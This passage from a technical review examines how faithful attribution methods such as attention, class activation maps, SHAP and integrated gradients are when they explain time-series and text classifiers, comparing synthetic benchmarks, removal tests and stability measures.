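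The benchmark also included a removal test. Because Ismail and colleagues had made the data, they could replace highlighted readings with fresh background, which keeps the altered series closer to the training distribution than zeros or blurring would. They argue that the series stays within that distribution, which is not quite right because a box with half its readings erased never occurs in training.

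Even so, a steep fall in accuracy did not indicate a good map. The methods with the steepest falls had the lowest precision and recall in most cases. This can happen when a few planted readings are enough to determine the label, because a map can identify those few and still misplace most of its other scores.

### Temporal saliency rescaling

Ismail and colleagues proposed a remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, that works on top of any attribution method:

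1. For each time step, set all channels to zero at that step, recompute the map, and add up the absolute changes over the whole map. The total is the step's time score.
2. For each step whose time score exceeds a threshold, do the same with one channel at a time. This gives each channel a score, and the final score of a reading is its channel score multiplied by its time score.

Suppose masking step 12 changes the map by 6 in total and masking step 30 changes it by 0.5. With a threshold of 1, step 30 scores zero. If masking channel A at step 12 changes the map by 4 and masking channel B there changes it by 0.5, their final scores are 6 × 4 = 24 and 6 × 0.5 = 3.

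The table shows results for the temporal convolutional network. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and Deep SHAP approximates SHAP scores for neural networks. Precision is the area under the weighted precision curve. The accuracy area is smaller when accuracy falls faster.

| Map | Middle box, precision | Middle box, accuracy area | Moving box, precision | Moving box, accuracy area |
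|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.328 | 64.90 | 0.229 | 95.35 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.344 | 68.30 | 0.288 | 94.05 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.300 | 64.00 | 0.247 | 92.90 |
| Gradient, rescaled | 0.381 | 62.20 | 0.326 | 84.00 |

Rescaling improved the gradient on every measure, but the result is still modest. The middle box covers more than 35% of the readings, so random scores should reach a precision of roughly that much. On the middle box, the removal test and the planted truth rank the three ordinary maps in opposite orders. SmoothGrad has the steepest fall and the lowest precision, while Deep SHAP has the shallowest fall and the highest precision.

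The method also takes a lot of computation. For a series of 50 channels and 50 steps, it needs 300 extra maps if a tenth of the steps pass the threshold, and 2,550 if all of them do. A variant that scores steps and channels separately needs 100. Rescaling did not improve SmoothGrad or Gradient SHAP, another method that adds noise.

A more basic problem is that rescaling measures changes in the map rather than in the classifier's output. The gradient of a linear classifier's score is the same for every input, so masking a reading doesn't change the gradient map. The rescaled map is therefore blank, even though the classifier uses every reading with a nonzero weight.

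### A label that depends on two segments

Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, made two objections to the earlier benchmark. A constant shift lets a network classify from an average without learning anything about the order of the readings. Scoring a map against the planted part also assumes that the network uses all of that part and nothing else.

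Their own data has six channels of 500 steps, each carrying a slow wave. Two randomly chosen channels also get a faster wave lasting 100 steps, with a frequency between 10 and 50. The label depends on whether the two frequencies add up to at least 60. Each of the other four channels has a 50% chance of getting a distracting square wave. A classifier that read only one of the two segments could get about 75% of the labels right, so a much more accurate one must usually read both. It doesn't have to read all of either segment, because each holds two to ten cycles and a few may be enough to estimate the frequency.

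Turbé and colleagues did not score the maps against the planted segments. They ran a removal test on networks trained to expect gaps. During training they replaced up to 80% of the readings with random noise, in blocks of up to seven steps, and they used the same noise in the test. This resembles the fine-tuning of Zheng and colleagues, except that the map explains the network trained on the gaps, with no separate copy. The measure is the area under the curve of the relative fall in the predicted probability as the highest-scoring readings disappear. A larger area is better. On the planted data the areas were:

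| Method | Recurrent | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.554 | 0.757 | 0.943 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.480 | 0.659 | 0.929 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.439 | 0.717 | 0.800 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.291 | 0.335 | 0.362 |
| Random scores | 0.302 | 0.312 | 0.407 |

Shapley value sampling, which estimates SHAP scores by revealing readings in random orders, came first or tied for first in eight of the nine combinations of network and dataset, including engine and heart recordings. KernelSHAP estimates the same scores by fitting a linear model, but it did worse than random in four of the nine.

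A change of distribution might still explain the falls, although Turbé and colleagues say it cannot. Random blocks of up to seven steps will hardly ever wipe out one 100-step segment and leave the rest of the series intact, but the test does this when the map is good.

Turbé and colleagues also checked whether scores are proportional to the effect of the readings. Readings that hold 10% of the total positive score should account for about 10% of the fall. No method kept to this proportion, so they treat the scores only as a ranking.

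In *Improving the Evaluation and Actionability of Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series*, Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2024) found weaknesses in these measures and extended the measures by averaging over several fillers and replacing readings in chunks. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) uses the extended version but notes that it still ignores readings with zero or negative scores, and that replacing only those with positive scores may not change the prediction much.

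Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo (2024), in *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods*, examined individual series as well as averages. On a four-channel version of the planted data, replacing the 15% of readings that Deep SHAP ranked highest lowered the score by 0.66 on average. But the score hardly moved in two of the four series they show. In those two, the highlighted readings were scattered over the whole series, while in the other two they clustered on the planted wave.

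A small fall doesn't always mean the map is wrong. If one planted frequency is 50, the sum reaches 60 whatever the other is, so removing the other segment shouldn't change the label. Wei and colleagues recognise that some series are less sensitive than others, and when they calibrated the transformer's confidence to check, the ranking of methods did not change.

They also described the spread using the skewness and kurtosis of the drops in score. High kurtosis means that most series give similar results, but it can be misleading on its own because a method that fails on nearly every series also gives similar results. KernelSHAP had high kurtosis for this reason. The plots of the full distribution are more informative than either number.

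### Scores that depend on the class

Averages can also hide differences between classes. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) ran removal tests on four public datasets of engine noise, chip manufacturing and household electricity use, with a ResNet and InceptionTime, a convolutional network that runs filters of several lengths in parallel. They replaced readings in order of attribution score, once from the highest down and once from the lowest up. Their degradation score is the average gap between the two resulting probability curves. It ranges from −1 to 1, and higher values indicate a better map.

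On the engine dataset FordA, with InceptionTime and zeros as the filler, occlusion maps scored 0.205 on average. Baer and colleagues then subtracted half the difference between the two classes' averages, which left −0.001. With two equally common classes, this adjusted score equals the worse class's score, so the other class must have scored about 0.41. Occlusion therefore looked useless for one class even though it looked good for the other with the same network and filler.

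Baer and colleagues suspect that networks associate particular filler values with particular classes. In the simplest case, where a classifier detects a fault, erasing the fault makes a faulty series look normal, but erasing part of a normal series does not create a fault. The removal test can then work only for the faulty class, however good the maps of normal series are. When Baer and colleagues tried constant fillers from −2 to 2, the best value varied with the dataset and the network. They recommend reporting results for each class, which takes almost no extra effort.

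Real data can't show whether the maps are worse for one class or the test just works less well for that class. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) therefore made the informative part known by adding a level shift, pulse, wave or trend at a random place in 150 steps of noise. In four datasets the pattern was twice as strong in class 1 as in class 0, and in the other four it was twice as long. They compared the degradation score with the area under the precision–recall curve, rescaled so that a random map gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1.

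The maps were better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets when measured against the planted window, but better for class 0 in six of the eight on the removal test. The rank correlation between the two measures across individual series ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. In one example, ResNet separated weak from strong waves with 99.7% accuracy. Its occlusion maps scored 0.31 for weak waves and 0.68 for strong waves against the planted window, but 0.56 for weak waves and 0.23 for strong waves on the removal test with zeros.

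The conflict is less general than it appears from these totals, which average over two networks. The reversal comes mainly from ResNet. With InceptionTime, the removal scores favoured class 1 in more than half of the combinations of dataset, filler and method.

The planted window may also be the wrong ground truth for class 0. When the classes differ in the pattern's length, a short pattern is recognisable partly because it stops. A faithful map might then highlight the noise just after the window, where a longer pattern would have continued, and the test would count this as an error. Baer and colleagues raise a related problem with level shifts, where a network may use only the edges. On the datasets with short and long level shifts, both networks were 100% accurate, yet integrated gradients scored −0.10 for the long shifts, which is worse than random.

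### Does the classifier use the planted part?

In the middle box with independent noise of standard deviation 1, at least 875 planted readings are shifted by +1 or −1. A classifier that averages just three of them is right 96% of the time, which is above the 95% threshold. A faithful map of this classifier highlights only those three, so it misses more than 870 of the planted readings.

At the other extreme, a classifier can add up all 2,500 readings without locating the box. The planted readings contribute at least 875 to the sum, and the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 50, so this classifier is almost never wrong. Even if the box covered only 5% of the readings, it would be right about 99% of the time. A faithful gradient map of this classifier is flat, so the map's precision is no better than random. Low precision in this benchmark could therefore mean that the map is unfaithful,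 or that it is faithful to a classifier that uses every reading.

Redundant signals cause the same problem. Suppose a 100-step series contains the same pattern at steps 21–30 and 71–80, and a classifier has learned to use only the first copy.

| Map | Precision | Recall | Area under the precision–recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| First copy only (faithful) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Both copies equally (unfaithful) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

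The unfaithful map scores higher. A removal test would judge this case correctly, since erasing the second copy does not change the classifier's output. But if either copy alone is enough for the classifier, the removal test fails, as it can with "great" and "liked". The two kinds of test fail on different classifiers, so a disagreement between them does not show which one is wrong.

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) reports a check of a published image benchmark whose makers had claimed to know which part of each image was informative. The claim failed because a single trained model could be accurate on the foreground alone, the background alone, and both together.

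Even when researchers plant the only informative part of an input, a map that highlights something else can be faithful. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) tests class activation maps on geometric shapes pasted over busy cartoon scenes, and treats any highlight on the background as definitely an error because the background does not predict the shape. But a classifier can use an uninformative feature to cancel a disturbance, as in the linear example in the discussion of ROAR, and a faithful map has to show that feature.

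Baer (2026) released *xaitimesynth*, software that generates series with planted informative windows, records where those windows are and computes the standard scores, so that researchers no longer have to write their own code for each study. He warns that unintended differences between the classes, such as in their overall statistics, can leak the label and give the network a shortcut.

Standardising each series after planting is one way to create such a difference. Suppose the level shift covers 60 of 150 steps and is 1 in one class and 2 in the other. Scaling every series to a standard deviation of 1 then reduces the standard deviation of the background noise to about 0.90 in the first class and 0.71 in the second. A classifier could use this difference to identify the class from the 90 steps outside the window about nine times in ten.

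Researchers can check for some of these problems before they score any map. If they replace the planted window with fresh background after any standardising, accuracy should fall to chance. If they plant two signals, they can erase each in turn to see whether the classifier needs both. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021) varies the training data to control what the model relies on. It argues that tests based on *expected* reasoning fail when a model relies on something else, which is when people most need a heat map.

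*AttributionLab* (2023) builds the network by hand, as Kechris and colleagues did for frequencies, because no dataset can guarantee which features a trained network will use. The features that the handmade network uses are known with certainty, so a method that fails to identify them is faulty. A method that passes this test may still fail on a trained network, whose calculations are usually much less orderly.

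## Attention and activation maps compared with other explanation methods

Attention weights and class activation maps take almost no extra computation once a classifier has made its prediction, while SHAP can take hours on the same inputs. The slower methods are justified only if they are more faithful. Testing this requires running several methods on the same classifier and inputs, and few studies that do so include attention or activation maps.

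### How far the methods agree on text

Jain and Wallace compared attention with gradients and leave-one-out scores. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) compared it with five newer methods: LIME, integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP, Deep SHAP and DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline back through the network. They trained an LSTM with attention pooling and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on two film-review datasets and three datasets of sentence or question pairs. They ranked every token in 500 test inputs per dataset and computed Kendall's τ between the rankings. For DistilBERT, they used attention rollout. The rankings depend on how the methods represent missing words, even though the study included no removal test. LIME leaves out random words, and the other four methods used a padding token as the baseline where they needed one.

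| Average τ | LSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention with the other methods | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| The other methods with one another | 0.35 | 0.09 |

In the LSTM column, attention agrees less with the other methods than they agree with one another, as Jain and Wallace also found. The pattern reverses in DistilBERT, where attention rollout agrees with the other methods more than they agree with one another. For single sentences from film reviews, the τ between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT was 0.87 in the LSTM and 0.05 in DistilBERT. In a transformer, low agreement with other methods therefore doesn't count against attention any more than it counts against those methods.

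Neely and colleagues conclude that rank agreement doesn't measure the quality of an explanation, because several different rankings may each capture part of what a model does. That seems right, but the disagreement still matters to someone looking at a single map. When two respectable methods rank the words in almost unrelated orders, the choice of method largely determines which words look important.

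### Rankings of explainers for time series

Nguyen, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2023), in *AMEE*, rank explanation methods for time series with a panel of classifiers, which they call referees:

1. Train up to five classifiers of different types on the original data and keep the accurate ones. The candidates include a ResNet and ROCKET, which feeds the responses of thousands of random filters to a linear classifier.
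2. For each map, replace a growing share of the highest-scoring time steps in the test series and record each referee's accuracy. There are four fillers: the mean at that time step, the mean over all steps, and random draws from a normal distribution fitted to either.
3. Compute the area under each accuracy curve, rescale the areas for each pair of referee and filler, average them, and rescale again so that the best method gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

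One study tested eight explainers on 15 public datasets. SHAP maps of ROCKET averaged 0.84, SHAP maps of a pattern-matching classifier called MrSEQL 0.73, integrated gradients 0.56, and random maps 0.37. LIME did worse than SHAP on the same two classifiers, averaging 0.41 and 0.55. On GunPoint, random maps scored 0.81 and beat four of the eight explainers.

None of the eight was an attention map or a class activation map, so the ranking isn't direct evidence about either. It measures what Nguyen and colleagues call informativeness, meaning how well a map finds the parts of a series that help classifiers in general. It doesn't measure faithfulness, because the referees need not include the classifier that a map explains. If one network relies on a shortcut that the referees don't use, a faithful map of that network will score badly.

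The scores also depend on which methods are compared. A 0 means last place, and adding a very bad method would raise all the other scores. A perfect map of the planted part came first on nine of ten artificial datasets, which is reassuring. But on one of the harder datasets, integrated gradients scored a middling 0.53 even though its maps matched the planted part less well than random maps did.

Serramazza and colleagues did include a class activation map, the dCAM method for series with several channels. They used the planted data of Turbé and colleagues with two extra channels, which makes 4,000 readings per series, and averaged the removal scores over three fillers: zeros, the overall mean and the mean at each time step. They had tried other fillers as well and dropped those that failed to separate the explainers from random maps. For the ResNet that dCAM requires, the results were:

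| Method | Match with planted part | Removal score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| dCAM | 0.396 | 0.393 | 29 minutes |
| Occlusion, one reading at a time | 0.154 | 0.667 | 1.9 hours |
| SHAP, by sampling | 0.131 | 0.416 | 53 hours |
| Random scores | 0.052 | 0.391 | |

The match is measured by the area under the precision–recall curve. dCAM has by far the best match, but its removal score is no better than random. This may be partly because the removal score in the table depends only on the highest-ranked readings. dCAM ranks first on a second score, which also checks that replacing the low-ranked readings has little effect. So dCAM seems good at distinguishing the pattern from the background but poor at finding the readings within the pattern that affect the output most.

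Most of SHAP's disadvantage came from scoring single readings. Serramazza and colleagues also divided each channel into 5 to 20 chunks and gave each chunk one score. SHAP's match on the same network rose from 0.131 to 0.584, above dCAM's. On a transformer, the running time fell from 6.3 hours to about 7 minutes, roughly as expected from scoring 80 chunks instead of 4,000 readings. Chunks suit the planted pattern because it is a continuous stretch. Averaging dCAM's map over the same chunks might have helped it too, but the researchers didn't try that.

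On real data, dCAM was unimpressive. Its removal score for recordings of people jumping was 0.47, compared with 0.56 for SHAP and 0.39 for random maps. For recordings of an overhead lift, it scored 0.36, barely above the 0.35 for random maps.

### Attention and integrated gradients on hospital records

In the most direct recent comparison, *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained five models on 48-hour intensive care records from two large American databases. The records covered more than 130 variables, such as heart rate, blood tests and drug doses. The models predicted death in hospital, readmission within 30 days, and a stay of more than seven days. To test a map, the researchers replaced each highlighted measurement with the same patient's reading of that variable taken closest to it in time. They scored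 the map by averaging comprehensiveness over several shares of replaced measurements.

| Model | Attention | Integrated gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.053 | 0.060 | 0.002 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.019 | 0.051 | 0.003 |
| STraTS (transformer) | 0.016 | 0.067 | 0.007 |
| HyMaTE (hybrid) | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.002 |

Integrated gradients scored higher than attention on three of the four models that had both scores, by a large margin on two and a small one on the plain transformer. The two methods effectively tied on HyMaTE. These scores are averages over six combinations of task and database, and the order can differ in individual combinations. For example, when the plain transformer predicted death on the older database, attention scored 0.100 and integrated gradients 0.086.

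Some of the gap may come from the setup. Yeo and colleagues tried two baselines for integrated gradients and kept the one that gave more faithful maps, while attention had no such setting to tune. The baseline they kept was the typical value of each variable, so the method scores how much a reading's departure from normal contributed. The filler also changes only the value and leaves the measurement in the record. If a model relies on the fact that staff ordered a test, the filler leaves that evidence in place, though attention may rightly highlight the measurement. Still, the large gaps for two models are hard to attribute to the filler alone, since it produced near-ties on the other two.

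The paper's own method, which looks for recurring patterns in a model's internal representation, beat both on every model except STraTS. But it is trained to choose patterns that preserve the prediction when kept and weaken it when removed, which is close to what the test measures.

### A comparison on DNA that stops short

In *AttnGen*, Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi (2026) set out to check attention against gradients in a classifier that decides whether a sequence of 200 DNA letters comes from a human or a worm. During training, their method computes an attention weight for each letter, hides the letters with the lowest weights, and penalises the network if its prediction changes. Hiding the 10% of letters with the lowest weights raised accuracy from 95.8% to 96.7%, while hiding random letters under the same penalty gave 95.9%. All runs used one random seed.

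They then took 3,000 sequences and replaced the letters that had the largest gradients with a padding symbol. Accuracy fell from 96.9% to 82.4% after ten letters were replaced and to 72.2% after fifty. They conclude that the learned importance scores align with the model's predictions. But they report removal results only for letters ranked by gradient, so these results can't show whether ranking by attention would have selected the same letters or done better than chance.

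The published formulas make good agreement unlikely. A letter's attention weight depends on the average of the numbers in its embedding, and the embedding depends only on whether the letter is A, C, G or T. Every A in a sequence therefore gets the same weight, regardless of its position or neighbors, so the weights can't single out a meaningful run of letters. The classifier also doesn't use these weights to compute its prediction, whereas in attention pooling the weights directly affect the score.

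### Classifiers that read only a selection

Another response to these doubts is to change the classifier so that the explanation limits its input. In a select-then-predict model, an extractor processes the whole text and selects some tokens, and a classifier receives only those.

FRESH, which Jain, Wiegreffe, Pinter and Wallace introduced in 2020, brought together the opposing authors from the attention debate. It has three stages:

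1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts and compute a heat map for each text, from attention or gradients.
2. Keep the highest-scoring tokens, or the highest-scoring continuous passage, up to a fixed length.
3. Train a new classifier on the kept tokens alone.

The heat map in the first stage does not need to be faithful, because it is only used to choose the tokens. If the tokens are poorly chosen, the new classifier will be measurably inaccurate.

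HardKuma, from Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), trains the extractor and the classifier together. The difficulty is that keeping or dropping a token is a yes-or-no choice, and gradients can't pass through it. HardKuma draws a number $k$ between 0 and 1 from a distribution whose shape the extractor controls, stretches it slightly beyond both ends, and clips the result:

$$m = \min\bigl(1, \max(0,\; l + (r-l)\,k)\bigr), \qquad l < 0,\; r > 1$$

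The classifier receives the token's embedding multiplied by $m$. If $k$ is uniform, $l = -0.1$ and $r = 1.1$, then $m$ is exactly 0 with probability 1/12 and exactly 1 with probability 1/12. The extractor can shift the distribution towards 0 or 1, and gradients can pass through the values in between.

Masks should set irrelevant tokens to exactly zero, because a partly masked token can still carry evidence. Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026), in *What You Read is What You Classify*, trained a network to produce masks for an existing DNA classifier, with values from 0 to 1 that multiply the embeddings. The classifier identified the right genus for 71.7% of unmasked sequences, averaged over genera, 69.9% of masked ones, and 5.7% when the masks were inverted. Rounding the original masks to 0 or 1 reduced accuracy to 40.9%, so they may not have cleanly separated relevant from irrelevant tokens.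 Either the partly masked tokens had supplied evidence the classifier needed, or the classifier couldn't handle tokens being removed entirely. Training a classifier on inputs where each token is either kept or removed, as in FRESH, avoids both problems.

Such models can be called faithful by construction because the classifier never receives the dropped words, so their content can't influence how it labels the selection. This guarantees perfect sufficiency without any test, but it doesn't guarantee comprehensiveness, since the dropped words might also have been enough for the same label.

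The main objection is that the extractor reads the words it drops, and nothing explains its choice. Suppose it is trained jointly with the classifier and learns to pass on a comma from negative reviews and a full stop from positive ones. The classifier can then label every review correctly from one punctuation mark. It does use only that mark, but the extractor has already decided the label. Training the classifier separately, as FRESH does, removes the reward for developing such a code, but the choice of passage can still reflect a judgement that the passage doesn't show. The selection also doesn't show how much each kept word contributed, and it explains the new model rather than the one the developer started with.

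### A change that flips the label

A counterfactual example shows what a stretch of a GunPoint curve would have to look like for the label to be different, whereas a heat map can only mark the stretch. Native Guide, which Delaney, Greene and Keane published in 2021, builds a counterfactual by finding the most similar training series of another class and copying its stretch with the highest class activation scores into the series being explained. If the label doesn't change, it copies a longer stretch.

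Anyone can check the result by running the classifier on the altered curve, but a flipped label doesn't show that the activation map was faithful. Copying the entire guide would turn the series into the guide, so the label will eventually flip even if the map gave a poor starting point. A short copied stretch is therefore better evidence of faithfulness than a long one. The copied readings are realistic, but the joins with the original series may not be. A different guide could also produce a different, equally valid counterfactual.

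### Time series classifiers built to show their evidence

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorMoE*, cut a series into short patches and compute each class score as a sum over them:

$$z_c = \sum_p \pi_p\, e_{p,c}$$

Here $e_{p,c}$ is patch $p$'s evidence for class $c$, and the weights $\pi_p$ add up to 1. This is the formula for attention pooling, but the explanation shows the product of weight and evidence instead of the weight alone. The advantage over an LSTM is that $e_{p,c}$ comes almost entirely from the patch's own readings. The rest of the series affects it only through a single number, which measures how closely the patch resembles the average patch. A reader can therefore state what share of the score comes from a given stretch of the curve, which isn't possible with an ordinary class activation map when the receptive fields are wide. But the weights depend on all the patches,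 so a patch's share is not the amount the score would change if the patch were removed.

This transparency didn't reduce accuracy, as AnchorMoE had the best average rank of ten classifiers on 18 datasets. On four datasets with planted parts, its explanations matched those parts better than those of nine other methods, none of which was attention or a class activation map. The areas under the precision–recall curve ranged from 0.58 to 0.80. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that an exact split can also faithfully show that a classifier relies on background noise.

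*A Self-Explainable Model of Long Time Series* (Wang, Cheng and Suo, 2025) introduces EXCAP, which presents whole segments of a series as evidence. EXCAP takes attention weights from a separately trained LSTM, cuts the series where they change sharply, and classifies it from the segments. The reader sees patterns with a beginning and an end, whereas a heat map gives a score for each measurement. But the classifier also receives the low-attention segments and a frequency summary of the whole series, so it uses more than the highlighted segments.

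On brain recordings, Wang and colleagues set to zero the 15% of readings ranked highest in each model's map. The area under the precision–recall curve fell by 40% for EXCAP and by at most about 5% for any rival explainer. But they tested each model only with its own map, so EXCAP may have a better map or may simply be more sensitive to having readings set to zero. Testing EXCAP with random readings set to zero would help to distinguish these explanations.

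*Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues, 2026) describes ConceptTime, which represents a time series as a small set of concepts instead of individual readings. A forecasting model predicts each reading from the earlier ones, and ConceptTime cuts the series where the forecast errors are largest. It summarises how each segment differed from the forecast and assigns the segment to one or more of 8 to 32 clusters, which are the concepts. A small transformer then classifies the series from the concepts alone. A flat stretch after a calm period and the same flat stretch after a spike can belong to different concepts, whereas a heat map would colour both without showing that difference.

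The distance from each segment to its nearest concept gives another score, which is low when the input contains something the vocabulary can't describe. Heat maps don't provide this, because they divide up the score of any input, however unusual. However, the concepts are clusters of forecasting statistics that someone has to interpret afterwards, and the small transformer that combines them is unexplained.

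### When attention or a class activation map is a reasonable choice

The methods differ in what they require as well as in what they claim:

| Method | Access needed | Model runs per map | What the map claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Internal weights | 1 | How heavily the network weighted each position |
| Scaled attention | Weights and gradients | 1, plus 1 backward | How each position contributed, exactly or approximately |
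| Class activation map | Last convolutional layer | 1 | How the class score divides over last-layer positions |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | Tens to hundreds, each with a backward pass | How the change from a baseline divides over the input |
| Occlusion | Outputs only | 1 per position or chunk | What replacing each part does to the score |
| SHAP, by sampling | Outputs only | 1 per position or chunk, times the number of random orders | The average effect of revealing each part |

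Access to a model's internals often determines which explanation methods a user can choose. A user who can only submit inputs and read probabilities can't compute attention or activation maps. Some accurate time series classifiers, such as ROCKET, have no attention weights or trained convolutional layers to display.

A class activation map is a good choice when the network ends in average pooling and one linear layer, the series has one channel, and the receptive field is short compared with the pattern of interest. The map then shows exactly which stretch supplied the score and requires only one run. SHAP, which can take hours, instead measures the effect of changing the input. With several channels, the ordinary map doesn't show which one mattered, and the existing results don't support using dCAM without checking it against chunked occlusion or SHAP.

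For text, scaled attention is reasonable when a single pooling layer sits on an encoder that processes each word alone or with a few neighbours. It takes little more computation than raw attention. In a deep transformer, neither is guaranteed to be faithful, but no other method is consistently better. Attention beat gradients in most of Basu and Chakraborty's tests but usually lost to integrated gradients on the hospital records. A developer who needs maps for millions of inputs could still use attention in a deep transformer, after comparing it with occlusion and random maps on a few hundred inputs to the same model. For a single consequential decision, attention saves little computation, since occluding 80 chunks takes only 80 more runs.

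## Stability under small input changes and retraining

The comparisons so far used one map per input, from one trained network. A slightly different input or a second training run might have produced a different map. Stability is how little the map changes in these cases. It matters to users because it is hard to act on an explanation that disappears when a sensor reading changes by 0.1%. But a map can be stable or faithful without being both.

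### Small changes to the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured stability by a local Lipschitz constant, which is the largest change in the map per unit of change in the input:

$$L(x) = \max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert \le \epsilon} \frac{\lVert M(x')-M(x)\rVert}{\lVert x'-x\rVert}$$

Here $M(x)$ is the list of scores that a method gives to the input $x$, and $\epsilon$ limits how far the altered input $x'$ may be from $x$. A low constant means a stable map. No particular value counts as good, so the constant is mainly useful for comparing methods on the same inputs. The search for the worst $x'$ computes a new map at every step. The researchers allowed 200 steps for most methods and 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower.

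Words can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, so for discrete inputs, one stability test compares an input $x$ only with other test examples within a distance $\epsilon$ of it. Another option is to paraphrase the text. In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026), paraphrasing film reviews lowered a stability score by 9% to 23%, depending on the transformer and the dataset.

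On handwritten digits, small input changes affected the maps of every method that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tried, LIME's most of all. In a photograph of a dog, a barely visible change moved the predicted probability from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but produced a very different gradient map. Some of LIME's instability may not come from the network. LIME and sampled SHAP both sample randomly, so two runs on an identical input can disagree, and dividing that disagreement by a tiny distance gives a huge constant.

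A map that gives every position the same score on every input has a constant of 0, the best possible, but contains no information about the classifier. A faithful map can have a very large constant. Suppose a classifier outputs the reading of sensor A when a control reading is above 0.5 and that of sensor B when it is below, and both sensors read 1. With the control at 0.501, removing A changes the output and removing B does not. At 0.499, the reverse is true. A faithful map must therefore move all its credit from A to B, which gives a ratio of about 700 for an input change of 0.002.

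Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that whether a map should be stable when the model isn't depends on the map's purpose. Someone debugging a model needs an exact trace of how it uses the input, including any erratic use, while someone studying the phenomenon behind the data may want only the evidence that the model uses consistently. A map of only the consistent evidence is less faithful because it leaves out part of what the classifier used.

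*Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) concluded that most methods are unstable even when the model is stable. However, it is difficult to know whether a model is stable. A prediction that barely changes is weak evidence, because the two-sensor classifier gives the same output on both sides of the threshold while its use of the input changes completely. The same problem limits a bound on changes in the map in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026), which multiplies how much the output can change with the input by how much the map can change with the output. This product would help separate the model's contribution to instability from the map's, but in the two-sensor case the map changes while the output doesn't, so no finite bound of this kind exists.

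### Noise and shifted windows in time series

In *Don't Get Me Wrong*, Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022) compared nine methods on six time series datasets, using two kinds of convolutional network. They made small random changes to each series and recorded the largest resulting change in the map. LRP, Grad-CAM, KernelSHAP and guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation, were fairly stable. LIME, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient were less stable. The researchers suggest that KernelSHAP was more stable than LIME because it is a more constrained version of the same procedure.

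*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad's Lipschitz constant is at most $G/(2\sigma)$, where $G$ is the largest gradient of the model and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the added noise. This bound does not rule out SmoothGrad's poor result, because it applies to an exact average over all possible noise. Löffler and colleagues averaged 60 noisy copies, so chance differences between two sets of copies remain. The bound is also loose when $G$ is large. Raising $\sigma$ tightens it, but the map then describes the network's average behaviour over a wider neighbourhood of the input.

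At least for the plain convolutional network in this study, which ends in max pooling, Grad-CAM is stable because it averages the gradient over positions, which discards the information about which position supplied the score. Suppose a filter's responses at two positions are 1.00 and 0.99. The score comes entirely from position 1, but after a tiny change that reverses the order, it comes entirely from position 2. Grad-CAM's coefficient is ½ in both cases, so its map changes only from (0.50, 0.495) to (0.495, 0.50).

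LRP and guided Grad-CAM also often gave similar maps after Löffler and colleagues replaced the networks' weights with random numbers. The maps' stability may therefore come more from the methods than from what the networks learned.

Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, tested whether saliency maps rank the readings in a series in the same order when the window shifts. They placed each series at the start, middle or end of one channel in a four-channel frame of random noise. Across five datasets, the average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) for integrated gradients was 0.77 to 0.95 with an LSTM, 0.05 to 0.19 with a temporal convolutional network, and 0.03 to 0.32 with a transformer.

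The LSTM's maps were consistent because they put most of the importance on the last time steps, wherever the real series was. On electricity-demand data, an occlusion method's maps for the LSTM had a τ of 0.87 but ranked at most 7% of the real readings among the most important. The same method's maps for the transformer had a τ of −0.05 but ranked 83% to 93% of them that highly. The transformer's maps looked far less stable despite identifying the signal much better, but τ compares the order within the real readings, which may be nearly arbitrary if they all contribute about equally.

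In another test, Balestra and colleagues swapped the channel containing the series with a noise channel and checked whether the highlights moved with it. With integrated gradients, τ was only 0.07 to 0.25 for the temporal convolutional network. But they trained separate classifiers on the swapped and unswapped data, so these figures reflect both the swap and the retraining.

### Retraining with another seed

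Training involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. A number called the seed fixes these choices, so two runs that differ only in the seed can produce different networks with the same accuracy.

In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) tested BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each on four datasets: financial headlines, single sentences from film reviews, whole reviews, and biographies labelled by profession. They trained each classifier twice, with different initial weights in the layers above the pretrained encoder. For the inputs that both versions labelled alike, they took the top quarter of tokens in each map and computed the Jaccard overlap, $|A\cap B|/|A\cup B|$. Two equal-sized sets that share 72% of their tokens have an overlap of 0.72/1.28, or 56%. Two quarters chosen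 at random would overlap by about 14%.

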